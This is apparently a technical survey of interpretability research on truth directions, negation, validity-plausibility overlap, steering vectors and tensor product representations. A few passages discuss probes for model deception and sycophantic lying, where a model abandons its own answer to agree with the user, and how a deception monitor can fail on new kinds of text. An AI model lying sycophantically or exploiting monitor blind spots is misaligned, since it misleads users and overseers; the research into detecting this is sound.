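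Applied to this formula, with "true" and "affirmative" as the two concepts, the four-state test gives 4t_P, since the μ terms and t_G cancel. The difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. A researcher who uses only affirmative statements will therefore extract t_G + t_P, up to a scale factor. Its strength on negated statements is

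(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between the two directions. If they have equal lengths, the extracted direction cannot separate true from false negated statements. If t_P is longer, the extracted direction scores false negated statements higher than true ones. For example, with perpendicular directions of lengths 1 and 2, the strength is 1 + 4 = 5 on affirmative statements and 1 − 4 = −3 on negated ones.

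The relative lengths of t_P and t_G change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers t_G explained the larger share. If these shares are roughly proportional to squared lengths, a direction learned from affirmative statements should point the wrong way for negated ones at layer 7 and be close to useless for them at layer 12. Their probe, trained on affirmative statements about cities, had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10 and worked well on them in the middle layers. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the model, which Bürger and colleagues happened to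 observe because they chose layer 12.

Poulis and colleagues take the early dominance of t_P as a sign that the probes capture sentence polarity. But polarity alone can't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia", since both are affirmative. In these datasets, τp is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The early layers may therefore represent the association between Paris and France, and later layers may incorporate the "not".

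Which part of the activation counts as an interaction depends on the concepts the researcher starts with. If the two concepts are "the claim without 'not' is true" and "the statement is negated", then t_P is the ordinary vector for the first concept, and the four-state test gives an interaction of −4t_G. The same was true of the Othello board, where "my" piece versus "your" piece combines the colour of a piece with whose turn it is.

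One of Bürger and colleagues' findings is hard to reconcile with the new description. True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not along t_P. These comparisons contain no "not", so if t_P represented the truth of the claim without "not", they should separate along t_P as well. t_P might instead represent whether the named things are associated, as Paris and France are but two arbitrary numbers are not. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model does not treat comparisons as either affirmative or negated, and their data fit both explanations.

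### Combinations that a model may not use

Negation is a special case because a model that combines it with a claim learns something useful. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported that linear probes could also read combinations with no obvious use. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of affirmative and negated statements about cities. He then trained a probe on LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether the statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both (the XOR of the two features). The probe's accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect. When he shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect each feature but no longer beat the 75% baseline for XOR, so the result depended on what the model had learned.

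If models do this for every pair of concepts, probes should often fail on new data, for the same reason as with negation. Suppose concept A has vector u when averaged over the two values of B, and the interaction adds w when B is present and subtracts w when B is absent. A probe trained only on texts without B learns u − w, and its strength on texts with B is |u|² − |w|². If u and w are equally long, the probe fails completely on texts with B, even though B never varied in training and so could not have been correlated with A. If w is half as long as u and perpendicular to it, the strength falls only from 1.25|u|² on texts without B to 0.75|u|² on texts with B, and the probe still works.

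Marks found that a probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked on the "Bob" statements, while one trained on affirmative statements did much worse on negated ones. The Alice-and-negation combination also accounted for much less of the variation between states than either feature alone. This would explain why probes often transfer, but not why the combination exists.

Replies to the post offered several explanations in which the model never uses the XOR. One is that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads divide a fixed amount of attention among positions, so a head that helps to fetch two features may contribute less to each when both are present. A probe can find this difference as long as it is consistent. Marks himself gave the most weight to another explanation, in which many useful features each correlate slightly with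 the combination and a probe adds up their weak signals. A third commenter proposed that early layers compute many arbitrary combinations in case later layers use them. Negation might be an exception, because working out what a negated sentence means requires roughly an XOR with "not".

The size of the effect is also uncertain. A commenter who tried a similar experiment with product reviews and a different model got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, no better than the baseline. Others tried Pythia-70m, a very small model, and beat 75% only at the last layer and one stage of training. Marks's probes had 5,120 weights, but his city datasets had only about 1,500 statements each. Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, which he traced to how he had split a small dataset into training and test sets. He then repeated the experiment with 10,000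 inputs and a different pair of features.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, not only probed for but also intervened on a combination that has a clear purpose. They gave a model an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. If both sentences describe the same event, the claim is false when exactly one of them is negated, so the answer depends on the XOR of the two negations.

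Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of a state to swap between two prompts so that the answer changes in a predicted way. Swapping in the representation of "the polarities agree" should change the answer when the source prompt differs in one polarity and leave it unchanged when the source differs in both. A subspace that held only one sentence's polarity would fail this check. They report causally effective subspaces for the combination in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. The learned subspaces also worked for other ways of expressing negation. But whether the agreement subspace transferred depended on whether the two sentences described the same event, so even the representation of the combination seems to vary with context.

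### How far truth directions carry over

Larger models seem to handle negation more consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' capability, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also tested only one layer per model, so some of the failures may come from the choice of layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found t_G and t_P about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version.

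Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes most of the problem. In *Social Priors* (2026), a general truth direction fitted to Qwen3-32B with Bürger and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones. Wording does not explain such results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with classifiers that saw only the words of each statement. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, the wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama 2. In some other transfers between datasets, the wording classifier scored well below chance because its cues reversed, so a reversed result does not always reflect how the model represents truth.

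Contexts other than negation also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the new truth direction almost orthogonal to the old one. Probes also failed when the task required counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same task with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82, so the information was present in the activations, but in a different direction.

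In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of contexts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They did not transfer to sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, or to a setting where a prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. In the second setting, the researchers counted true statements as lies because they went against the request. A probe for literal truth should therefore have had an AUROC near 0, and a probe for compliance with the request should have had one near 1. The AUROC was around 0.55 for both kinds of lying, so the probes tracked neither property well.

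A single probe trained on all the settings together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two. They also acknowledge the less interesting possibility that the model has no general concept of truth. If each domain has its own truth vector and these vectors are nearly orthogonal, their sum will still classify every domain correctly.

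Their steering experiment on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gives this possibility some support. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this gap by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which suit some of the domain-specific directions better.

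### Regions in place of global directions

If directions vary with context, one response is to stop requiring them to be the same everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model activation space with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical method that divides the space into regions and gives each one its own directions. A state in region k has the form

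h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of the matrix Wₖ are its local directions, and z says how far the state lies along each of them. Shafran and colleagues gave every region ten directions, and trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million states from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The training needs no labels. It adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed states as probable as possible, and the fitted model then gives each new state a probability of belonging to each region.

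One region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Moving a state towards the region's centre makes words like "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. Moving it along one local direction makes "League", "Football" and "Hockey" more likely, and another direction does the same for "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress". Related regions also tend to be neighbours. A language model judged that 61% of a sample of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

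The method did well at localization, which means finding the part of a state that controls a particular answer. In Gemma, it scored 85.7 for the continent a place belongs to, compared with 71.7 for sparse autoencoders and 84.2 for distributed alignment search, which trains on labelled examples. It also narrowly beat distributed alignment search on continents in Llama, but did worse than it in the other six comparisons. On a multiple-choice task in Llama, it scored 70.5, while principal components, a much simpler method, scored 74.3. For continents, countries and languages in Gemma, the centres alone did about as well as the centres and local directions together. For the multiple-choice task, which depends on the position of the correct answer, using only the centres cut the score from 80 to 39.

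To steer the models, Shafran and colleagues moved a state part of the way to a region's centre, replacing h with (1 − α)h + αμₖ. They scored the resulting text on its fluency and how well it matched the intended concept. In Gemma, the median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except at one of the two layers. The method also beat difference-of-means vectors in most settings, but a supervised steering method and plain prompting did better still. The formula removes part of the original state, whereas the other vectors were only added to it, so the methods differ in how they change a state as well as in how they find concepts.

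None of this shows that a direction's meaning depends on context. The method allows each region to have different directions, but it would also fit states that are sums of fixed vectors. If a few strong concepts were each either present or absent, the states would form a cluster for each combination, and the method could give each cluster its own centre even if the directions inside them were all the same. To show dependence on context, a researcher would have to compare how the same concept changes the state in several regions. The localization and steering benchmarks do not make this comparison, and they don't include truth or negation.

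For negation, the local and global descriptions can give identical states. A local model could put affirmative and negated statements in separate regions, with t_G + t_P as the truth direction for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. A global model would use t_G and t_P everywhere and let the sign of t_P's weight depend on polarity. The local description is more convenient when a researcher doesn't know in advance which contexts matter, while the global one makes it easier to see what the contexts share.

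### Using a direction on new kinds of text

Suppose a researcher extracts a direction for deception from ordinary chat and wants to use it on a model that writes code. The researcher can check whether it will work by computing the average difference between deceptive and honest states on code, then taking its dot product with the direction. This is a better check than the score on held-out chat, because those texts share the context of the training texts. If the dot product is positive, deceptive states still score higher on average than honest ones. If it is near zero, the direction doesn't separate the two on average, and if it is negative, a monitor would tend to flag the honest cases.

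A researcher who knows which contexts matter can cancel the interaction by giving them equal weight. The average of t_G + t_P, for affirmative statements, and t_G − t_P, for negated ones, is t_G. A mixture of 80% affirmative and 20% negated statements gives t_G + 0.6t_P, which still fails on negated statements if t_P is long enough. However, balancing works only for contexts the researcher has thought of. In Ying and colleagues' study, the probes trained on five kinds of truth still missed sycophantic lies.

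The training texts also limit what the researcher can call the direction. On affirmative statements, "this is true" and "this would be true without a 'not'" have the same labels, so no amount of such data can show which of them a probe has learned. The researcher can justify the name "truth" only after testing the direction on negated statements, where the labels differ, at the layer where they plan to use it.

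## Why the directions for validity and plausibility overlap

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid despite its false conclusion. An argument can also be invalid and have a true conclusion, as in "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines." People tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion, and language models make the same mistake. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause in the models' activations. They found that a model's direction for validity overlaps heavily with its direction for plausibility, by which they mean truth in the real world.

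### The bias and the two directions

The researchers used 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, built from ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had plausible conclusions, and about 42% were valid. Ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, labelled each argument "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after reasoning step by step. In a separate task, the models labelled 1,056 single statements "true" or "false".

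When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered without step-by-step reasoning, it correctly judged every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. On invalid arguments, it scored 98% when the conclusion was implausible and 67.5% when it was plausible. Bertolazzi and colleagues average these two gaps to get the content effect, which is 0.35 for this model. A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means the answers depend entirely on it. Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 for immediate answers and from −0.01 to 0.15 after step-by-step reasoning.

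The researchers extracted both directions as differences of means, at the last token before the answer. To capture the model's own judgement, they sorted the states by the label the model gave rather than the correct one. The validity direction is the average state before "valid" minus the average state before "invalid", and the plausibility direction is the same difference for "true" and "false". To test a direction, they added it when the model was about to give the negative answer and subtracted it when the model was about to give the positive one. This reversed nearly every answer in late layers and almost none in early layers.

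The paper compares the directions in the layers where steering reversed more than 75% of answers. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models it describes most fully, the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. Two control directions had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction. One came from judging whether requests were harmful or harmless, and the other from judging whether one term is a broader category than another (a hypernym) or a narrower one (a hyponym).

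Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where the plausibility direction could reverse most validity judgements and the validity direction could reverse most plausibility judgements. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, a cosine 0.1 higher between the two directions was associated with a content effect about 0.06 higher (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10). But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the cosine, so the overlap alone is not enough to produce the effect.

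### What a difference of means contains

Even if a state is exactly a sum of fixed concept vectors, a difference of means does not in general return one of them. Suppose each concept is either present or absent, and concept B adds the vector u_B whenever it is present. In the average over texts that contain concept A, u_B has the weight P(B|A), the share of those texts that also contain B. In the average over texts without A, its weight is P(B|not A). The vector u_A has a weight of 1 in one average and 0 in the other, and anything common to all the texts cancels. The difference is therefore

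u_A + Σ [P(B|A) − P(B|not A)] u_B

where the sum runs over all the other concepts.

Suppose concepts A and B have orthogonal vectors u_A and u_B, each of length 1. If B is present in 90% of the texts with A and 10% of those without it, as in the earlier example of thunder and lightning, the direction extracted for A is u_A + 0.8u_B. Its length is √(1 + 0.64), or 1.28, so its cosine with u_B is 0.8/1.28, or about 0.62. This is within the range that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured, even though the model's own vectors are orthogonal. If each concept occurs in half of the texts, the direction extracted for B from the same texts is u_B + 0.8u_A, and its cosine with the direction extracted for A is 0.98.

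The bracket depends only on the difference in B's frequency between the two groups, so B cancels if it is present in 90% of the texts in both. The cosine also depends on the length of B's vector. If u_B were twice as long as u_A, the same frequencies of 90% and 10% would give a cosine of 0.85.

### Possible sources of the overlap

The reported accuracies imply that valid arguments in the test set had plausible conclusions less often than invalid ones (75 of 162, compared with 120 of 222). The bracket for plausibility, which is positive when valid arguments have plausible conclusions more often, is therefore −0.08. Sorting the examples by their correct labels would thus have given the validity direction a slightly negative amount of plausibility.

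Sorting by the model's own labels changes this, because a biased model too often calls an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible. When Qwen2.5-32B answered at once, about 67% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The difference in brackets is therefore about 0.30, which would give a cosine of 0.29 if the underlying vectors were orthogonal and equally long. After step-by-step reasoning, the shares were 53% and 49% and the difference was 0.03, but the measured cosine was at least 0.48. If the training examples had similar proportions, plausibility's vector would have to be about 16 times as long as validity's for the labels alone to produce that overlap. The labels can therefore explain some of the overlap for immediate answers, but very little after reasoning.

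The labels also weaken the link between overlap and bias. If the four kinds of argument are equally common and the model outputs "valid" half the time, the bracketed term for plausibility equals the content effect exactly. A more biased model therefore gives a validity direction that contains more plausibility, even if the model represents the two concepts with orthogonal vectors. Sorting the states by these labels may produce some of the correlation in the regression.

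The overlap may also come from the answer the model is about to give. Answering "valid" or "true" means accepting what the prompt presents, and the states come from the token just before the answer. Suppose every state before an accepting answer contains a vector u_C, and no state before a rejecting answer does. The bracket for C is then 1, however carefully the researcher chose the arguments. The validity direction becomes u_A + u_C, and the plausibility direction becomes u_B + u_C. If all three vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5. If u_C is 22% longer than the others, the cosine is 0.6.

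The hypernym control used the same ten sets of terms as the syllogisms, and both controls required one of two words as the answer, so shared vocabulary and a shared format are not enough to produce the overlap. "Harmless" is also a favourable verdict, which is evidence against explaining the overlap by a direction for approval in general. But neither control requires the model to accept or reject a claim, so they do not rule out u_C. A better control would be a task such as checking spelling, which can have "correct" and "incorrect" as its answers but does not involve logic or facts about the world.

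A study of a different reasoning error shows how much an answer label can contribute to a steering direction's effect. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examined Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered "entailment" even when the premise was "Alice is married to Bob" and the conclusion was "Alice is married to Alice". The model was right only when "entailment" was the correct label, so a direction built from its right and wrong answers could not separate good reasoning from a preference for one label. Steering late in the network corrected all the errors when applied only to contradictions. But on 500 inferences of kinds the model had previously got 99.6% right, it lowered accuracy to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. Steering only at the final label corrected all the errors, while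 steering only during the preceding reasoning corrected none.

The steering results for validity and plausibility do not rule out a similar effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues always steered the model away from its current answer, so a vector that only made "valid" more likely than "invalid" would have passed their test. Such vectors should also work best in late layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly 24 families of concepts can be read in terms of the model's output. This measure predicted the largest effect of difference-of-means steering in five models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

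Steering across tasks adds less evidence than it seems to, because the cosine between the two directions already predicts the effect. The validity direction runs from the average "invalid" state to the average "valid" one. If the plausibility direction is equally long and has a cosine of 0.6 with it, adding the plausibility direction to the average "invalid" state moves it 60% of the way along the validity direction, which is past the midpoint. Typical answers would then change regardless of what caused the overlap.

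Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average state in the plausibility task from the average state in the validity task and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's states during validity judgements. At the best layer of Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07 and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. They interpret this as disentangling the two concepts. But adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the differences between plausible and implausible arguments at that layer, so the improvement must come from how later layers process the shifted states. Perhaps the shift makes them process the prompt more like a question about logic.

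The directions may therefore overlap because the model has a shared representation of validity and plausibility, or because both directions reflect a shared representation of accepting a claim. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the training data could cause the overlap, since most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. That would fit the results from small networks trained on bags of words, where words that occurred together acquired overlapping vectors.

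### What a cosine says about effects

Whether a cosine is high depends on how the researcher extracted the directions. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), steering vectors from different domains had average cosines of 0.37 to 0.78 with one another. A cosine of 0.6 would be unremarkable among those vectors but extremely unlikely between random directions in thousands of dimensions. The overlap between validity and plausibility stands out because the two controls had low cosines.

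*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved words along one semantic direction in three sizes of Gemma 3 and measured how the models' judgements changed on other scales. These side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the directions, and reached about 10 percentage points for the closest pairs in the smallest model.

The overlap between two directions does not always predict whether their effects overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) extracted directions for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering one trait also changed behaviour related to others. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that directions for risk dispositions and for personality profiles overlapped, but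 they kept 72% and 76% of their effects on the model's self-reports when other groups of directions were removed one group at a time.

Successful steering does not determine a concept's exact direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the effect on behaviour hardly changed. A researcher could therefore find several politeness vectors that work about equally well but have different cosine similarities with the formality vector.

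### Steering as addition in log-odds

Treating concepts as separate directions can still give accurate predictions about steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assume that a state is a sum of nearly orthogonal concept vectors, with little interference among them. They use this to predict how steering combines with examples in the prompt. Their formula is for the log-odds of a behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability:

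log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the starting value. The constants a and γ determine how strongly steering and examples affect the result, and α gives each additional example less effect than the one before.

Suppose b is −4, a is 2, and the prompt has no examples. Steering strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 then give probabilities of about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. If examples in the prompt add 2 to the log-odds, the whole curve shifts without changing shape, and the model reaches 50% at a strength of 1 instead of 2.

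Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model up to 128 answers from a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would say various statements. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so a vector that only favoured "Yes" would not have helped. In the validity task, by contrast, the label and the judgement always went together. They fitted the four constants to results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

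The effect of steering on the probability is roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1, then tapers off. The formula predicts this, because equal steps in log-odds produce smaller changes in a probability that is already near 0 or 1. The formula held only for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. In Phi-4 Mini, steering had no clear effect. The predictions are for averages over 100 prompts, and individual prompts may behave less regularly.

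The experiments are good evidence for part of the bag-of-concepts assumption, as a working approximation. They show that steering and examples hardly interact, so the four-state test, applied to log-odds instead of states, would leave a remainder near zero. They don't show that concept vectors are orthogonal, because the fitted value of b would absorb any constant interference from other concepts in the prompts. They also don't show that a steering vector contains only one concept, since u_A + 0.8u_B could raise the log-odds of A just as steadily as u_A.

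### Checks on an extracted direction

One remedy that follows from the derivation is to balance the examples so that every other concept is equally common in both groups. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the effect of unbalanced examples. They extracted directions for ten concepts by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for the target concept. When about 90% of the examples came from a single topic, the extracted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's own direction, and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Removing the topic direction restored the score to 0.58, but this required knowing which topic to remove. Their own method, which suppresses directions along which the other concepts also vary, reached 0.54 without topic labels.

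When a researcher sorts states by the model's answers, balancing the inputs is not enough to separate validity from plausibility. One remedy is to compute the difference between "valid" and "invalid" answers separately for plausible and implausible conclusions, then average the two differences. The researcher also has to separate the judgement from the answer word, for instance by having "A" mean valid in half of the prompts and invalid in the rest. Making the directions orthogonal afterwards can remove information the model uses. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that directions for traits such as agreeableness and openness were correlated, and that forcing all of them to be orthogonal made steering much less effective.

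A direction found from balanced examples still needs testing on other kinds of text, as the truth directions did. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows why, using one neuron in an earlier language model. The Quora sentences that most activated the neuron were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking objects out of coats and briefcases. Each collection on its own suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron. Likewise, a direction found from syllogisms might need testing on mathematical proofs or arguments about probability before researchers call it a validity direction.

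Researchers also need to test steering separately, on cases where it should change nothing. For validity, these include arguments that the model already judges correctly. Yuan and Vlachos recommend comparing steering with adding a constant to the answer word's score. If the results are indistinguishable, the researcher has no evidence that steering changed the reasoning. Researchers also need to measure other traits, at every steering strength they intend to use. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a personality trait changed that trait about 8.8 times as much as it changed the others, which may be adequate for adjusting a chatbot's tone. For open-ended text, where side effects are harder to list in advance, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a language model to name the main concept that steering adds to each response. If the names vary widely across prompts, the vector is probably a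 mixture of concepts.

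## How a vector stores the order of a digit sequence

A bag can at least list truth, negation and validity, because they are properties that a text can have or lack, but it doesn't record the order of its items. The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 are the same bag, just as "dogs jump" and "jump dogs" were. A network can't reverse a sequence from its bag alone, because it has to output 7, 1, 2 for the first sequence and 1, 7, 2 for the second. Yet small networks learn to reverse sequences perfectly, even when the whole sequence has to pass through a single vector.

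In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this kind of problem a general objection to neural networks. As Wattenberg and Viégas summarize it, they argued that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing directed relations, such as which animal is perched on which. They held that a network could succeed only by implementing a system of symbols. Many of the replies proposed ways to combine vectors while keeping track of order.

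### Matrix binding

One repair changes each item's vector according to its position before adding it. To store an ordered pair of vectors x and y, choose two fixed matrices A and B and compute

r = Ax + By

For example, let 1 be [1, 0] and 7 be [0, 2]. Let A leave a vector unchanged and let B swap its two numbers. The pair 1, 7 becomes [1, 0] + [2, 0] = [3, 0], while 7, 1 becomes [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [0, 3]. A bag of concepts would represent both pairs as [1, 2].

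Two numbers are not enough to recover the items in a list of more than a few digits, but a vector with more dimensions can store them. Wattenberg and Viégas consider random orthogonal matrices A and B, which preserve lengths and angles. If the concept vectors vᵢ are nearly orthogonal, the vectors Avᵢ and Bvᵢ will probably be nearly orthogonal too. The dot product of r with Avᵢ gives the weight of concept i in the first position, and the dot product with Bvᵢ gives its weight in the second. Interference increases because the space now holds twice as many vectors. A list of six items needs six matrices, one for each position.

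Attention heads do something similar when they take information from another position, multiply it by a matrix and add the result to the residual stream. The match is inexact because a single head's matrix usually has low rank, so it discards part of the information, and because different heads' matrices aren't guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal.

### Tensor products

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed giving each position in a sequence its own vector. Each item is called a filler, and its position is called a role. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector binds the two, producing a grid called the tensor product. The sum of these grids represents the sequence.

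Let the fillers be 2 = [1, 1], 1 = [1, 0] and 7 = [0, 2], and let the roles be first = [1, 0, 0], second = [1, 1, 0] and third = [0, 1, 1]. Each grid has two rows and three columns.

| Filler and role | Upper row | Lower row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in first position | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 in second position | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 7 in third position | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Sum for 2, 1, 7 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 2 |

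The same steps for 2, 7, 1 give the rows [1, 1, 1] and [3, 2, 0], so the two sequences now differ.

Unbinding recovers the item in a chosen role using a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For the second position, that vector is [0, 1, −1]. Its dot products with the two rows for 2, 1, 7 are 1 − 0 = 1 and 2 − 2 = 0, which gives [1, 0], the vector for 1. Its dot products with the rows for 2, 7, 1 give [0, 2], the vector for 7. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

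The grids can be much larger than a network's state. If each filler and role has 64 numbers, a grid has 4,096 entries, while a small network's state might have 256. Researchers therefore write the grid as one long list, multiply it by a matrix W to shrink it, and add a constant b. For any one role, multiplying a filler by the role vector and then by W has the same effect as multiplying the filler by a single matrix. A tensor product representation in this form is therefore a kind of matrix binding, with one matrix per role. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major schemes of this type are special cases of the tensor product representation, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme a network uses.

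### Replacing a network's encoder with a formula

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested whether trained networks store sequences in this way. They trained recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a single state, to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. For each task, they trained a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM. None of the six networks made errors on unseen sequences.

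Each network has an encoder, which turns the sequence into a state, and a decoder, which produces the output from that state. Zhang and McCoy froze the network and fitted the tensor product formula to the encoder's final state, learning the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b. They then gave the decoder the formula's result instead of the real state. On average, the decoder still produced the whole sequence correctly 99.97% of the time, and the formula had an R² of 0.9385, so it explained about 94% of the variance in the states. The fit was worst for the plain network that reversed sequences, with an R² of 0.83. But that network's decoder made no errors, so it did not depend on the variance the formula missed.

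Zhang and McCoy also tried sentences with the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs, with subject, verb and object as the roles. For three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search, R² was between 0.90 and 0.94. For the last layer's state at the full stop in the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, it was between 0.64 and 0.74. They suggest that the fit is weaker for the language models because those states weren't trained to summarize a sentence.

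They did not compare the formula with an unordered one. That comparison is hardly necessary for the digit experiments, because a decoder given only the set of six different tokens would guess their order correctly about once in 720 attempts. It matters more for the sentences. Suppose each noun adds one vector as a subject and an orthogonal vector of the same length as an object. An unordered formula that used the average of the two in both positions would still explain half of the variance due to nouns, and it would explain more if the two vectors were similar. Much of an R² of 0.7 could therefore reflect which words are present rather than their order.

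### Comparisons with an unordered formula

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) fitted the formula with several sets of roles, including an unordered bag that gave every item the same role. For networks that copied sequences of one to six digits, the bag did poorly. Roles that recorded each digit's distance from both ends gave over 99% accuracy with a standard recurrent network. Distance from the start alone gave 87%, and distance from the end alone gave 11%.

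The same paper found that a bag was nearly adequate for four sentence encoders of the time. For the encoder Skip-thought, the bag's error was 0.45 and the best ordered formula's was 0.42, on a scale where fitting random vectors gives 1. Order mattered more in some entailment tests. For the encoder SPINN, classifiers gave the same answer on the formula's vectors as on the encoder's own in 76% of cases when the formula used roles from a parse tree, and in 58% when it used the bag. The paper conjectured that these encoders stored a bag of words plus incomplete information about structure.

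Whether a bag is adequate seems to depend on the network's task. In their 2026 work on symbolic structure, McCoy and colleagues found that the bag always fit poorly when they trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. It fit well when they trained the networks to sort the letters alphabetically, a task whose output doesn't depend on the input order. The number of roles doesn't explain these results, since a scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles but did worse than the scheme based on distance from both ends, which had 21.

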